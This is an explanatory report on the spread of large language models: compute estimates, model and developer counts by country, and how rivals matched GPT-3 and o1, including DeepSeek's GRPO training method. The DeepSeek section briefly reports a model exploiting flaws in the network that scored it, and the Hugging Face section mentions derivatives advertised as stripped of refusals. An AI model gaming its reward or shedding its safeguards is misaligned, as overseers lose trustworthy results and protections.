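# How Large Language Models Have Spread Across Universities, Companies and Countries, and What This Does to Secrecy

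## What a language model is made of, and which parts can spread

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, and usually train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model about ten times larger than any earlier one of its kind. For some months no other group had a model as good. Since then companies and universities in many countries have built models that match or beat it.

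Diffusion is the usual word for the spread of models, data, code and know-how from one group to others. It raises the questions of whether exchange between groups makes the whole field advance faster, and whether secrets become harder to keep as more groups become able to build a model. Neither question has a good answer for AI as a whole, because the parts of an LLM project spread in very different ways. A trained model is a file that can be copied, and a new method may fit into one sentence, but a building full of chips can't be passed on in either way.

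### From text to weights

Building a language model starts with collecting text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe filtering 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to 570 gigabytes. They removed near-duplicates and added sources they considered better: two collections of books, English Wikipedia, and web pages gathered by following links. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The filtered Common Crawl text came to about 410 billion tokens. The team also used the sources it considered better more often, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training but using less than half of the Common Crawl text.

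The architecture is the network's design, which is chosen before training. Most leading models are transformers, in which text passes through a stack of layers, and a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the text that matter most for the token being processed. A set of numbers, called weights or parameters, determines what each layer does to the text. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. Before training, the weights are typically random and the output is gibberish.

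Pre-training adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a text. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of "four score and seven", where the most likely next word is "years". The network predicts a word, and the training software compares it with the word that actually follows, then shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. After hundreds of billions of repetitions, the weights hold a good deal of grammar and general knowledge. This stage now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts.

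Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers then post-train it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Reinforcement learning is also largely how developers make reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

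Training a language model now takes more stages than it used to. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a fairly small model, lists pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with several other models as teachers. Brown and colleagues only pre-trained GPT-3. A group that wants to match a leading model today therefore has to find out about many more steps than a group trying to match GPT-3 did in 2020.

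Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's file would take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

### Training compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A simple estimate serves for most purposes:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains the factor of 6. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The software then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter because it involves two calculations, each roughly the size of the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the parameters,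 and the other finds how it depends on the values that one layer passes to the next. Together, the forward and backward passes take about six operations per parameter for each token.

For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 because they use the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would take about ten years to do this. The estimate leaves out the attention operation, which Brown and colleagues put at less than 10 percent of the total for most models of that time.

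Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which changes how N is counted. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a layer in this design contains many sub-networks ("experts"), and a gate sends each token to only a few of them. Each token uses computation only in the parameters it passes through, so N must be the number of active parameters, not the total. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. Pre-training therefore took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, between nine and ten times as much as GPT-3. Using the total parameter count would overstate this by a factor of 31. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, some 300 times GPT-3, according to Inside Privacy's *International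 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Both calculations here count only pre-training tokens in D, so they leave out post-training. That omission matters more for reasoning models than it did for GPT-3. C also doesn't measure how good the model is. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that, under the formula, a developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train either a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Some splits produce much better models than others, and OpenAI's choice for GPT-3 turned out to be wasteful. Compute efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute.

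### Closed and open-weight models

Once the weights exist, the developer has to decide who may hold them. The weights of a closed model stay on servers the developer controls, and customers, if the developer allows any, send requests through a chat window or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and train them further. Rescorla reserves the term "open source" for models whose developer also publishes the entire training procedure, so that a third party could reproduce the model. Instella-MoE's developers make a similar distinction when they call their model "fully open" to separate it from open-weight rivals. Headlines and company announcements often use "open source" for any model with downloadable weights.

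A closed model can become open-weight within weeks. In its July 2026 launch post for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI offered the model only through its own apps and programming interface, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. At that point, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot had not disclosed the number of active parameters or the training data and methods, so outsiders could not fill in the formula above. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, together with a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, with each token going to 16 of 896 experts.

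A developer cannot close a model after releasing its weights, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that all of the most capable models were closed, though several good open ones existed.

### What others can copy, and what they cannot

A download produces a perfect copy of a model's weights. Containing them before release is a hard but familiar computer security problem, and after release it is hopeless. A group that downloads K3 can use it, alter it and inspect its architecture, but cannot tell from its 2.8 trillion numbers which texts Moonshot used for training or which experiments it tried and dropped. Running the model also takes some competence. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* describes mixture-of-experts models as harder to serve than ordinary ones, because they use a chip's memory irregularly and some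 experts can become bottlenecks.

A rival often doesn't need to copy a developer's training data, because it can collect the same text itself. Much of GPT-3's text, for example, came from a public archive. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, estimates that GPT-3's raw dataset cost around $660,000 to produce, far less than the computing cost. A developer has a better chance of protecting data it commissions from people, such as example answers and ratings for post-training, because that data takes expensive labour to produce and isn't available on the web.

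Code is stored in files, as the weights are, so a developer can keep it secret in the same way. This gives less protection, because a capable team can write its own training software. In the projects that Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities covers, the lack of public code caused a delay of between about two weeks and two months.

Algorithmic insights are techniques or design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train or run. They are the smallest items on the list and probably the hardest to keep secret. One example is the discovery that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. It can be explained in one sentence, and Cottier estimated that it cut the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third. An engineer who remembers it can take it out of the building without any documents or files. Other insights need more explanation,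 but companies often publish them voluntarily. Before K3 came out, Moonshot had published two changes to the transformer, one that makes attention over long texts more efficient and one that lets a layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Moonshot said that these, along with a sparser set of experts and better training and data recipes, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's.

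A group can read every paper and still fail to get a training run to work, because it also needs practical skill, such as knowing how to keep thousands of chips busy and notice early that something has gone wrong. Even at OpenAI, a bug caused a filter to miss some of the passages that Brown and colleagues had meant to remove from the training text because they overlapped with test questions. By the time they found out, a second training run would have cost too much. People who have been through such a run know where to look for problems next time. This skill spreads slowly, through working alongside people who have it or hiring them, and an employer keeps it for about as long as it keeps its staff. Cottier ranked expertise second among the obstacles that builders of GPT-3-like models faced.

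The first ingredient of a language model is computing power. A group that lacks chips cannot get them by copying, because each chip has to be manufactured and only one group can use it at a time. This makes hardware by far the easiest ingredient to count and control. Access to it can still spread, since groups can rent chips or borrow them from a sponsor. More importantly, better methods can substitute for hardware. A group that learns to train 2.5 times as efficiently is in about the same position as one that now has 2.5 times as many chips, so a government or company that guards its hardware but not its methods is protecting less than it thinks.

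### How they pass from group to group

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities works with four mechanisms of diffusion:

- Open publication. The original developers release something themselves, or agree to its release. It may be a paper, a dataset, training code or the weights.
- Replication. Another group trains a new model from scratch to match an existing one. Cottier requires the same architecture and scores within 2 percent of the original's on the same tests.
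- Incremental research. A group makes a fairly small change to a known method and ends up with something comparable or better, without trying to reproduce any particular model.
- Independent discovery, which he calls multiple discovery. Two groups reach the same result without learning it from each other.

These suited the period he studied. He set aside leaks and espionage because, as of 2022, they did not seem to have played a part. A list for the present has to be longer:

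- Distillation. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that it takes over some of the other's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this works even on closed models, and that some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. It needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a group catch up and does not by itself push the frontier, the highest ability of any publicly known model, further out.
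- Staff moves. People change employers and take their skill and their knowledge of methods with them.
- Leaks. Somebody with legitimate access makes weights, code or plans public without permission.
- Theft. An outsider or an insider takes them in secret, for one company or government to use.

Real cases mix several of these. A closed model can also spread without its weights getting out, when others publish enough of the datasets, tools, smaller models and method details needed to make one like it. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade.

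Independent discovery differs from the other routes because nothing passes between the groups, and it makes the effects of those routes harder to judge. Suppose OpenAI publishes a method that a second company would have found three weeks later anyway. The paper then saved that company little time, and keeping the method secret would have made little difference. If the company would have needed three years, the paper helped it greatly and secrecy would have been worth a lot. The effects of publication and secrecy both depend on how long the rival would have taken alone, but outsiders see only the paper and the rival's model that follows it.

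## How many language models exist, and who builds them

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, no other model matched it. By late 2026, the count ranges from a handful of developers to three million folders of files, depending on what one counts. Most of the figures here come from three sources. Hugging Face's *Models* page shows a running total for a website where anyone can publish a model. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a database of machine learning models going back to 1950 and estimates their training compute where it can. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, uses a selection of Epoch's entries.

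| What the count covers | Newest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories on Hugging Face | 3,192,960 | Autumn 2026 |
| All models in Epoch AI's database | More than 3,500 | Undated |
| Models above 10^23 FLOP, since late 2019 | About 450 | September 2025 |
| "Notable" models released in one year | 95 | 2025 |
| Developers at or near the frontier | Between 5 and 11 | Late 2026 |

The first four rows count image generators, biology models and other systems as well as language models, so they all overstate the number of LLMs to some degree. They also leave out many models.

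### Repositories on Hugging Face

A repository is a named folder that holds a model's files. According to AI World, which publishes charts about the AI industry, the first million repositories took more than 1,000 days to accumulate, counting from March 2022, and the second million took 335 days.

Many of these folders hold altered versions of somebody else's model. Four of the top thirty models on the site's list in autumn 2026 were versions of one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek: the original, one that outsiders had compressed, and two that outsiders advertised as free of the original's refusals. Several others on the list made images, video or speech.

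Developers most often start from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the end of November 2026 they had built more than 170,000 derivatives of it, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's figures. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face passage that puts the August total at 151,448, with Google's models second at 82,506. Much of this work is converting models from one file format to another. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) counts 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Qwen's own team published 54. That article summarizes Hugging Face's own analysis second-hand, so its details deserve some caution, though its total for Qwen matches the one Constellation Research quotes.

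Most of the three million may well be modified copies, but the published figures don't establish this. The derivatives of Qwen, Google's models and Meta's models came to about 290,000 in August, a tenth of all the repositories on the site at the time. The real share of modified copies must be higher, because this count leaves out many other model families and because derivatives are hard to identify. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 derivatives of Qwen by one method and over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

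Most repositories also see little use. Hugging Face reported in March that about half of them had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular models, 0.01 percent of the total, drew almost half of all downloads. The AI Wire puts the share with fewer than 200 downloads much higher, at 85.6 percent. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, but on either figure, the three million total is a very poor guide to how many groups can build a model. Somebody who compresses or fine-tunes Qwen needs only a download and a modest amount of computing.

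### Models above 10^23 FLOP

Epoch's database is much more selective. Its staff add models that set a record on a recognised test, drew many citations, won many users or mattered historically, along with others they come across in their research. It therefore records the history of machine learning but is a poor guide to how many language models exist. It is more useful when limited to models trained with large amounts of compute. Epoch calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a little under a third of what GPT-3 took.

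The running total on Epoch AI's chart of large-scale models rises like this:

| Date | Large-scale models so far |
|---|---|
| End of May 2020 (GPT-3) | 3 |
| End of 2021 | 13 |
| End of 2022 | 44 |
| End of 2023 | 163 |
| End of 2024 | 329 |
| September 2025 | 453 |

The list grew by about 180 models in the last twelve months of that series. At the same pace, the total would have passed 650 by the end of 2026.

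Epoch's list of machine learning systems above the threshold grew from 44 at the end of 2022 to 453, or about tenfold in less than three years. In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier identified only a handful of models like GPT-3, but much of the difference between that handful and 453 comes from the definitions. Cottier looked for language models that resembled GPT-3 in design and ability, while Epoch includes any machine learning system above the threshold, whatever it does and however well.

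Epoch AI also keeps adding older models to its count. An earlier tally had two models above the threshold from 2020 and a little over 40 from 2023, while the later chart shows about 120 for that year. The earlier tally evidently missed more than half of the 2023 models, so the figures for 2025 will probably rise as well.

Individual entries are uncertain because developers often don't say how much compute they used. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. A model with a speculative estimate of 10^24 FLOP could therefore be well below the threshold. These errors partly cancel out in a total of several hundred models, but they make it unwise to rely on any single entry.

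Passing the 10^23 FLOP threshold now shows mainly that a group can run a serious training project, whereas in 2020 it put the group at the frontier. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) puts the cost of a training run of this size at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which many universities and start-ups can afford. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, reaches the threshold after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens.

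Far fewer models pass a threshold a thousand times higher. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 notable models of that size by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If that projection holds, the number of models this large will grow much as the number of GPT-3-scale models did a few years earlier.

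### Notable models and leading developers

The AI Index counts 95 notable models for 2025, down from 98 in 2024 and 119 in 2023. Stanford HAI interprets this as a real fall in releases, alongside a growing concentration at the top. Some of the fall may come from how Epoch AI selects the models. A model can qualify through its citations, users, test results or training cost. Recent models have had little time to gather citations, which take years to build up. To qualify on cost, a model must have cost at least $1 million to train, or 1 percent of the most expensive run to date if that is higher. This threshold rises as training runs get more expensive, so a mid-sized model that qualified on cost in 2023 might not qualify today.

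OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) produced 42 of the 95 models. Anthropic had 7 and xAI 5. These numbers reflect release habits as much as ability. A company that sells one model in many sizes and versions will have a higher count than a company that releases a new model twice a year, even if the second company's models are better.

The number of developers at the frontier ranges from five to eleven, depending on how strictly one counts. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* says that "a handful" of companies and laboratories build the most powerful systems. Its data on chip use covers five leading developers, and a separate report covers China's six leading AI firms, which bring the total to eleven. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives some support for the higher count. It cites a ranking from 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four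 had open weights or a promise of them, so the leading companies have competitors close behind.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch estimates that the six Chinese firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. They can keep up for now with better methods and cheaper models, but they would struggle to fund spending on that scale from their revenue.

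### Countries

American developers lead in both notable and large-scale models, with Chinese developers second and those of other countries far behind. The AI Index lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. It assigns a model to every country where one of its authors works, so some models may be counted more than once.

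The web summary of the same chapter gives different numbers, 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the most likely cause is that the two versions use data from different dates. The full chapter uses a copy of Epoch's database from 12 February 2026, and according to a footnote, Epoch keeps adding both new and older models. A later copy would contain more 2025 models for both countries, which would explain the summary's higher numbers. The American lead is about 1.7 to 1 in both versions.

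Large-scale models show a similar pattern. Epoch attributes over half of them to the United States and a quarter to China, and says China's share has been growing. It lists 45 for the European Union and 42 for the United Kingdom. Epoch doesn't date these figures, but the accompanying chart ends in September 2025. The chart's data divide the models between countries differently, so the shares are best treated as approximate.

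Britain's 42 is a running total over several years, whereas its single notable model in the AI Index is for 2025 alone. The totals also depend on how each source assigns models to countries. Epoch's chart credits an international company's work to the country of its headquarters, so a London team working for an American company can add to the American total. The same chart puts joint projects by developers in different countries under "Multinational", whereas Our World in Data counts them once for each country involved.

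Our World in Data's version, updated in August 2026, lists twenty countries and territories with at least one large-scale model, including Bulgaria, Finland, Poland, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 2020, models of this size were rare everywhere. The ability to train them has since spread across much of the rich world and to some countries outside it, although most of the countries listed have produced very few.

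Countries can rank differently when people choose their models freely. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the site's downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's. Downloads measure how widely a developer's weights have spread, not who can train a model.

### Companies and universities

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or about 92 percent. Companies and universities made five together, other kinds of organisation made two, and academia alone made one. Universities used to contribute more. Between 2014 and 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing were each involved in 26 notable models and Carnegie Mellon University in 25, compared with 191 for Google.

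This exaggerates how far universities have dropped out. Tsinghua is still listed on four of the 2025 models and the University of Illinois on three, mostly for joint work that the AI Index puts in another category. Influential academic papers will also qualify later, once they have collected enough citations. At hundreds of thousands of dollars for 10^23 FLOP, a well-funded university group can still afford to train a model of GPT-3's scale, but not the larger models that companies train.

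Hugging Face's download figures show the opposite trend. Developers with no affiliation accounted for 17 percent of downloads before 2022 and 39 percent in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70 percent to 37 percent. Most of these developers compress, adapt and redistribute models that larger organisations trained. The Hugging Face figures therefore reflect that far more people can now modify a capable model, while the AI Index shows that training of the best models has become more concentrated in a few companies.

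### What nonprofits and governments build

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, develops a family of models called Olmo. One of them, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, has 32 billion parameters. Stanford HAI attributes nearly 90 times as many to xAI's Grok 4. It says the Olmo model achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, and credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But on at least one benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Olmo 3 scored well below the other models on Stanford HAI's chart, with 78.1 percent compared with their 91 to 96 percent.

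The formula gives an idea of how far apart such a project is from the frontier in compute. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Suppose that a model of Olmo's size trained on 10 trillion:

6 × 32 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about six times the compute used for GPT-3, and not far below the 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP used for Moonshot's Kimi K2. But it is only about a fiftieth of the 10^26 FLOP that Grok-3 passed in February 2025. The exact number of tokens hardly affects this comparison, because a model of this size would need some 520 trillion of them to reach 10^26 FLOP. Post-training adds to the total for a reasoning model like this one, but it would have to use about fifty times as much compute as pre-training to make up the difference. A nonprofit can therefore train a model with about as much compute as a good open-weight model from 2025, though the largest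 companies use far more.

According to Mozilla, a public consortium trained Switzerland's national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Very few companies release all three. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, only 4 came with open-source training code, and the developers of 80 released no training code. Olmo and Apertus are unlikely to set records, but someone who wants to train a language model can learn more from them than from a stronger model released only as weights.

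South Korea has chosen to back companies through its National Sovereign AI Initiative, which began in mid-2025 and named five to produce competitive domestic models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. Hugging Face noted that three South Korean models were trending on its site at once in February 2026. Trending reflects developers' interest, which tends to peak just after a release, and is weak evidence of ability. The AI Index offers somewhat better evidence. South Korea had five notable models in the index for 2025, the third most of any country, and LG AI Research helped develop four of them.

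The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also appear in Our World in Data's list. India has a national programme but had no entry of its own in August 2026. Either no Indian developer had trained a model using more than 10^23 FLOP by then, or Epoch had not yet recorded such a model.

Governments usually present these programmes as a way to depend less on foreign companies. A country with its own weights can run them on its own machines, under its own laws, and adapt them to its own languages, so it doesn't need a foreign developer's service. But it still relies on the same few hardware suppliers as everyone else. According to Stanford HAI, one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the American company Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

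### What the counts miss

The counts are least reliable for the largest and smallest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Epoch therefore has to estimate the compute from what is known about the hardware or from benchmark results. Stanford HAI says that American models seem to use more compute than Chinese ones, but that nobody can fully confirm this for recent years because the American developers haven't published their figures.

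A developer may also have models that it has not released. The AI Index has a category for unreleased models, but it can include only those that their developers have announced or described. A model that a company uses internally and never mentions will not appear in any of these counts. A company might therefore be months ahead of the best publicly known models without outsiders being able to tell.

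Among the least capable models, the gaps come from a lack of interest. Epoch says that a model well below the frontier is less likely to meet its criteria, and that its developer is less likely to document it publicly. Epoch's researchers search for new releases every week and check Chinese-language sources, but they could easily miss small projects in other languages. Hugging Face doesn't include closed models at all. In 2025, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through a programming interface without releasing the weights.

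The biggest problem with counting models is that the count is a poor guide to how far the ability to build them has spread, and better coverage would not fix this. OpenAI's 19 notable models of 2025 all drew on one organisation's knowledge. The 170,000 derivatives of Qwen spread Alibaba's weights very widely but passed on hardly any of its training experience. Counting only large models would not solve the problem either. According to the AI Wire's summary, most American open-weight releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models, so a list of large American releases would overstate the amount of independent training.

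The most useful count for studying exchange and secrecy is the number of groups that can train a capable language model from scratch, because each of them can leak a method or discover one on its own. None of these databases counts such groups, but a few dozen seems a reasonable rough estimate from their data. The AI Index names twenty organisations with at least one notable model in 2025: fifteen companies, four universities and Ai2. Some of them may have built on other people's weights or made something other than a language model, but the list also leaves out four of South Korea's five chosen companies, the Swiss consortium and developers in most of the twenty countries and territories that Our World in Data names.

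If so, the number of capable groups has grown much more slowly than the number of models, and at most eleven of them are near the frontier. A trick that helps only with the very largest training runs could leak from around ten places. A trick that helps at GPT-3's scale is useful to several times as many teams, and any of them might discover it independently.

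## How long rivals took to match GPT-3 and the first reasoning models

To match a developer that has pulled ahead, other capable groups have to notice the advance, decide to follow, work out the method and pay for the computing. Meta published the first successful copy of GPT-3 in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later. The second gap is about a fifth as long as the first, partly because the two figures measure different things. The rest of the difference has several possible causes.

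### The two years after GPT-3

Most of the evidence on GPT-3 comes from Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, which contains case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier worked from public documents and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Many of his numbers are best guesses, and the ranges below are his 90 percent intervals.

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. Outsiders didn't hear of Gopher until DeepMind published it a year later, 19 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier guesses that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing the paper. If so, DeepMind finished its model about 14 months after OpenAI did.

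Meta's model, OPT-175B, scored about 2 percent worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which just met Cottier's standard for a replication. Researchers could download the weights if Meta approved their request. Meta published the model 23 months after the GPT-3 paper but spent much less time building it. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, including 33 for the training run, and Meta published about four months after finishing. The work therefore began about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper.

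The only other explicit attempt to copy GPT-3 that Cottier knew of came from EleutherAI, an independent research collective, whose model had 20 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Meanwhile, companies in the United States, Britain, Israel, South Korea and China built nine models that resembled GPT-3 in design and ability, without trying to reproduce it. None of the companies made their models' weights widely available. So the 23 months measure how long it took until somebody wanted to copy GPT-3 and share the result, but the ability to build such a model had spread well before then.

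Copying also became much cheaper during the wait, as Cottier's estimates show:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final training run cost about a seventh of OpenAI's. Newer Nvidia chips could account for nearly all of the difference, since they were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Cottier also credits methods and software that had become public by then, which made the job technically easier.

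### What slowed rivals and what helped them

Computing power was the biggest obstacle, and expertise came second. Cottier estimates that the average project's total computing cost was 16 times its salaries (3 to 81 times). That ratio understates how much of an obstacle expertise was, because salaries don't include the cost of finding people who can do the work. He estimates that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience working with models of a billion parameters or more, including debugging at that scale.

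Skill and money could partly substitute for each other. With about $10 million to spend on computing, a developer could afford some failed runs and would need only about four people with that background. With about $2 million, nearly everything had to go right the first time, and Cottier thought only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware for that. He was 85 percent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after the paper.

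Groups without much money got furthest when others gave them free computing power. CoreWeave, then a cloud computing startup, let EleutherAI use its hardware for free in return for testing it. Sid Black, one of EleutherAI's main contributors, told Cottier that computing power had become the bottleneck, and later estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the group could have replicated GPT-3 with more chips. French research agencies gave BigScience, a large research collaboration, about €3 million worth of computing, which it used to train an open model called BLOOM.

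Free software also helped rivals catch up. OpenAI had not released or explained the software it used to spread GPT-3's training over many chips, but engineers at Nvidia published a toolkit, Megatron-LM, that did much of the same job. Meta, EleutherAI, BigScience and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all built on it. EleutherAI also copied training settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own. Cottier estimates this saved it about a month (with a range of zero to three months).

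In this diffusion cascade, each team published for its own reasons, and each release let more groups attempt the next step and publish in turn. A developer can slow the cascade by keeping its weights private, but it can't control what others publish.

### The effect of the GPT-3 paper

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help to rivals, ahead of borrowed chips and free software. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but in his view they built their own models only once they realised how useful such a model would be and how predictably language models improve with size.

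After the paper came out, interest rose sharply only when people with access to GPT-3 began posting examples on Twitter of what it could do. DeepMind was also already scaling up language models before it saw the result, according to Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, but he told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published, another group would have taken about six months (1 to 18 months) to discover either a model as good as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it, which describe the regular way a model's error changes with its size, data and computing. Because the estimate covers either discovery, and Gopher took seven months even with the papers available, the six months are best understood as the time to rediscover the idea, with most of the training still to come.

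Cottier's supporting evidence is thin. He estimated when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3 by combining three answers. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3's actual date. A version of the trend that allowed for unusually large models pointed to July 2020, only two months after. One researcher's offhand remark suggested a year. Weighted at 30, 50 and 20 percent respectively, these give an average of 11 months, but they vary so widely that the average is very uncertain. Still, the evidence suggests that several groups were unlikely to have been about to publish a similar model in the summer of 2020. Cottier thinks the decisive difference was OpenAI's willingness to spend so much on one model.

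### What OpenAI revealed about o1

By 2024 OpenAI was publishing far less about its methods. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, explains the approach in a few sentences. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed.

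The announcement also gave scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. With one attempt at each problem, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9 percent. The preview version of o1, which customers could use at once, solved 45 percent, and the full version solved 74 percent. Two charts were probably the most valuable part of the announcement for rivals, because they showed that the AIME score kept rising as OpenAI used more computing, both to train the model with reinforcement learning and to let it work longer on each problem.

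OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the underlying model, the training problems, the amount of computing or how it rewarded answers. It published a few chains of thought as examples, but users saw only summaries. Its reasons for hiding the full chains included "competitive advantage", the user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning.

Some of what OpenAI did reveal about o1 may have misled outsiders. It reported that o1 reached 93 percent on AIME when a "learned scoring function" picked the best of 1,000 attempts, and they could easily have concluded that elaborate search was an essential part of the method.

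### What DeepSeek had to work out

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues, describes the approaches that failed as well as the one that succeeded. The team tried rewarding each correct step of a solution in addition to the final answer, but gave this up because steps are hard to define and check, and because the model learned to exploit flaws in the network that scored them. The team also tried tree search, the technique behind DeepMind's Go-playing programs, which explores many branching continuations. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and the search tended to get stuck.

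What worked was simpler. For each training question, the model writes 16 answers. A program checks every final answer against the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and assigns a reward r. The training software then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of an answer = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less, and limits how far a single step can change the model. A second reward, with equal weight, is given for using the correct format, which keeps the reasoning separate from the final answer.

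DeepSeek calls this algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The more common method needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

A version called R1-Zero had only this training, with no human-written examples of reasoning, and went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME over 10,400 steps. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back and check its own work, but the answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, Guo and colleagues added a few thousand readable examples before this training, then a round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples and a second round of reinforcement learning afterwards.

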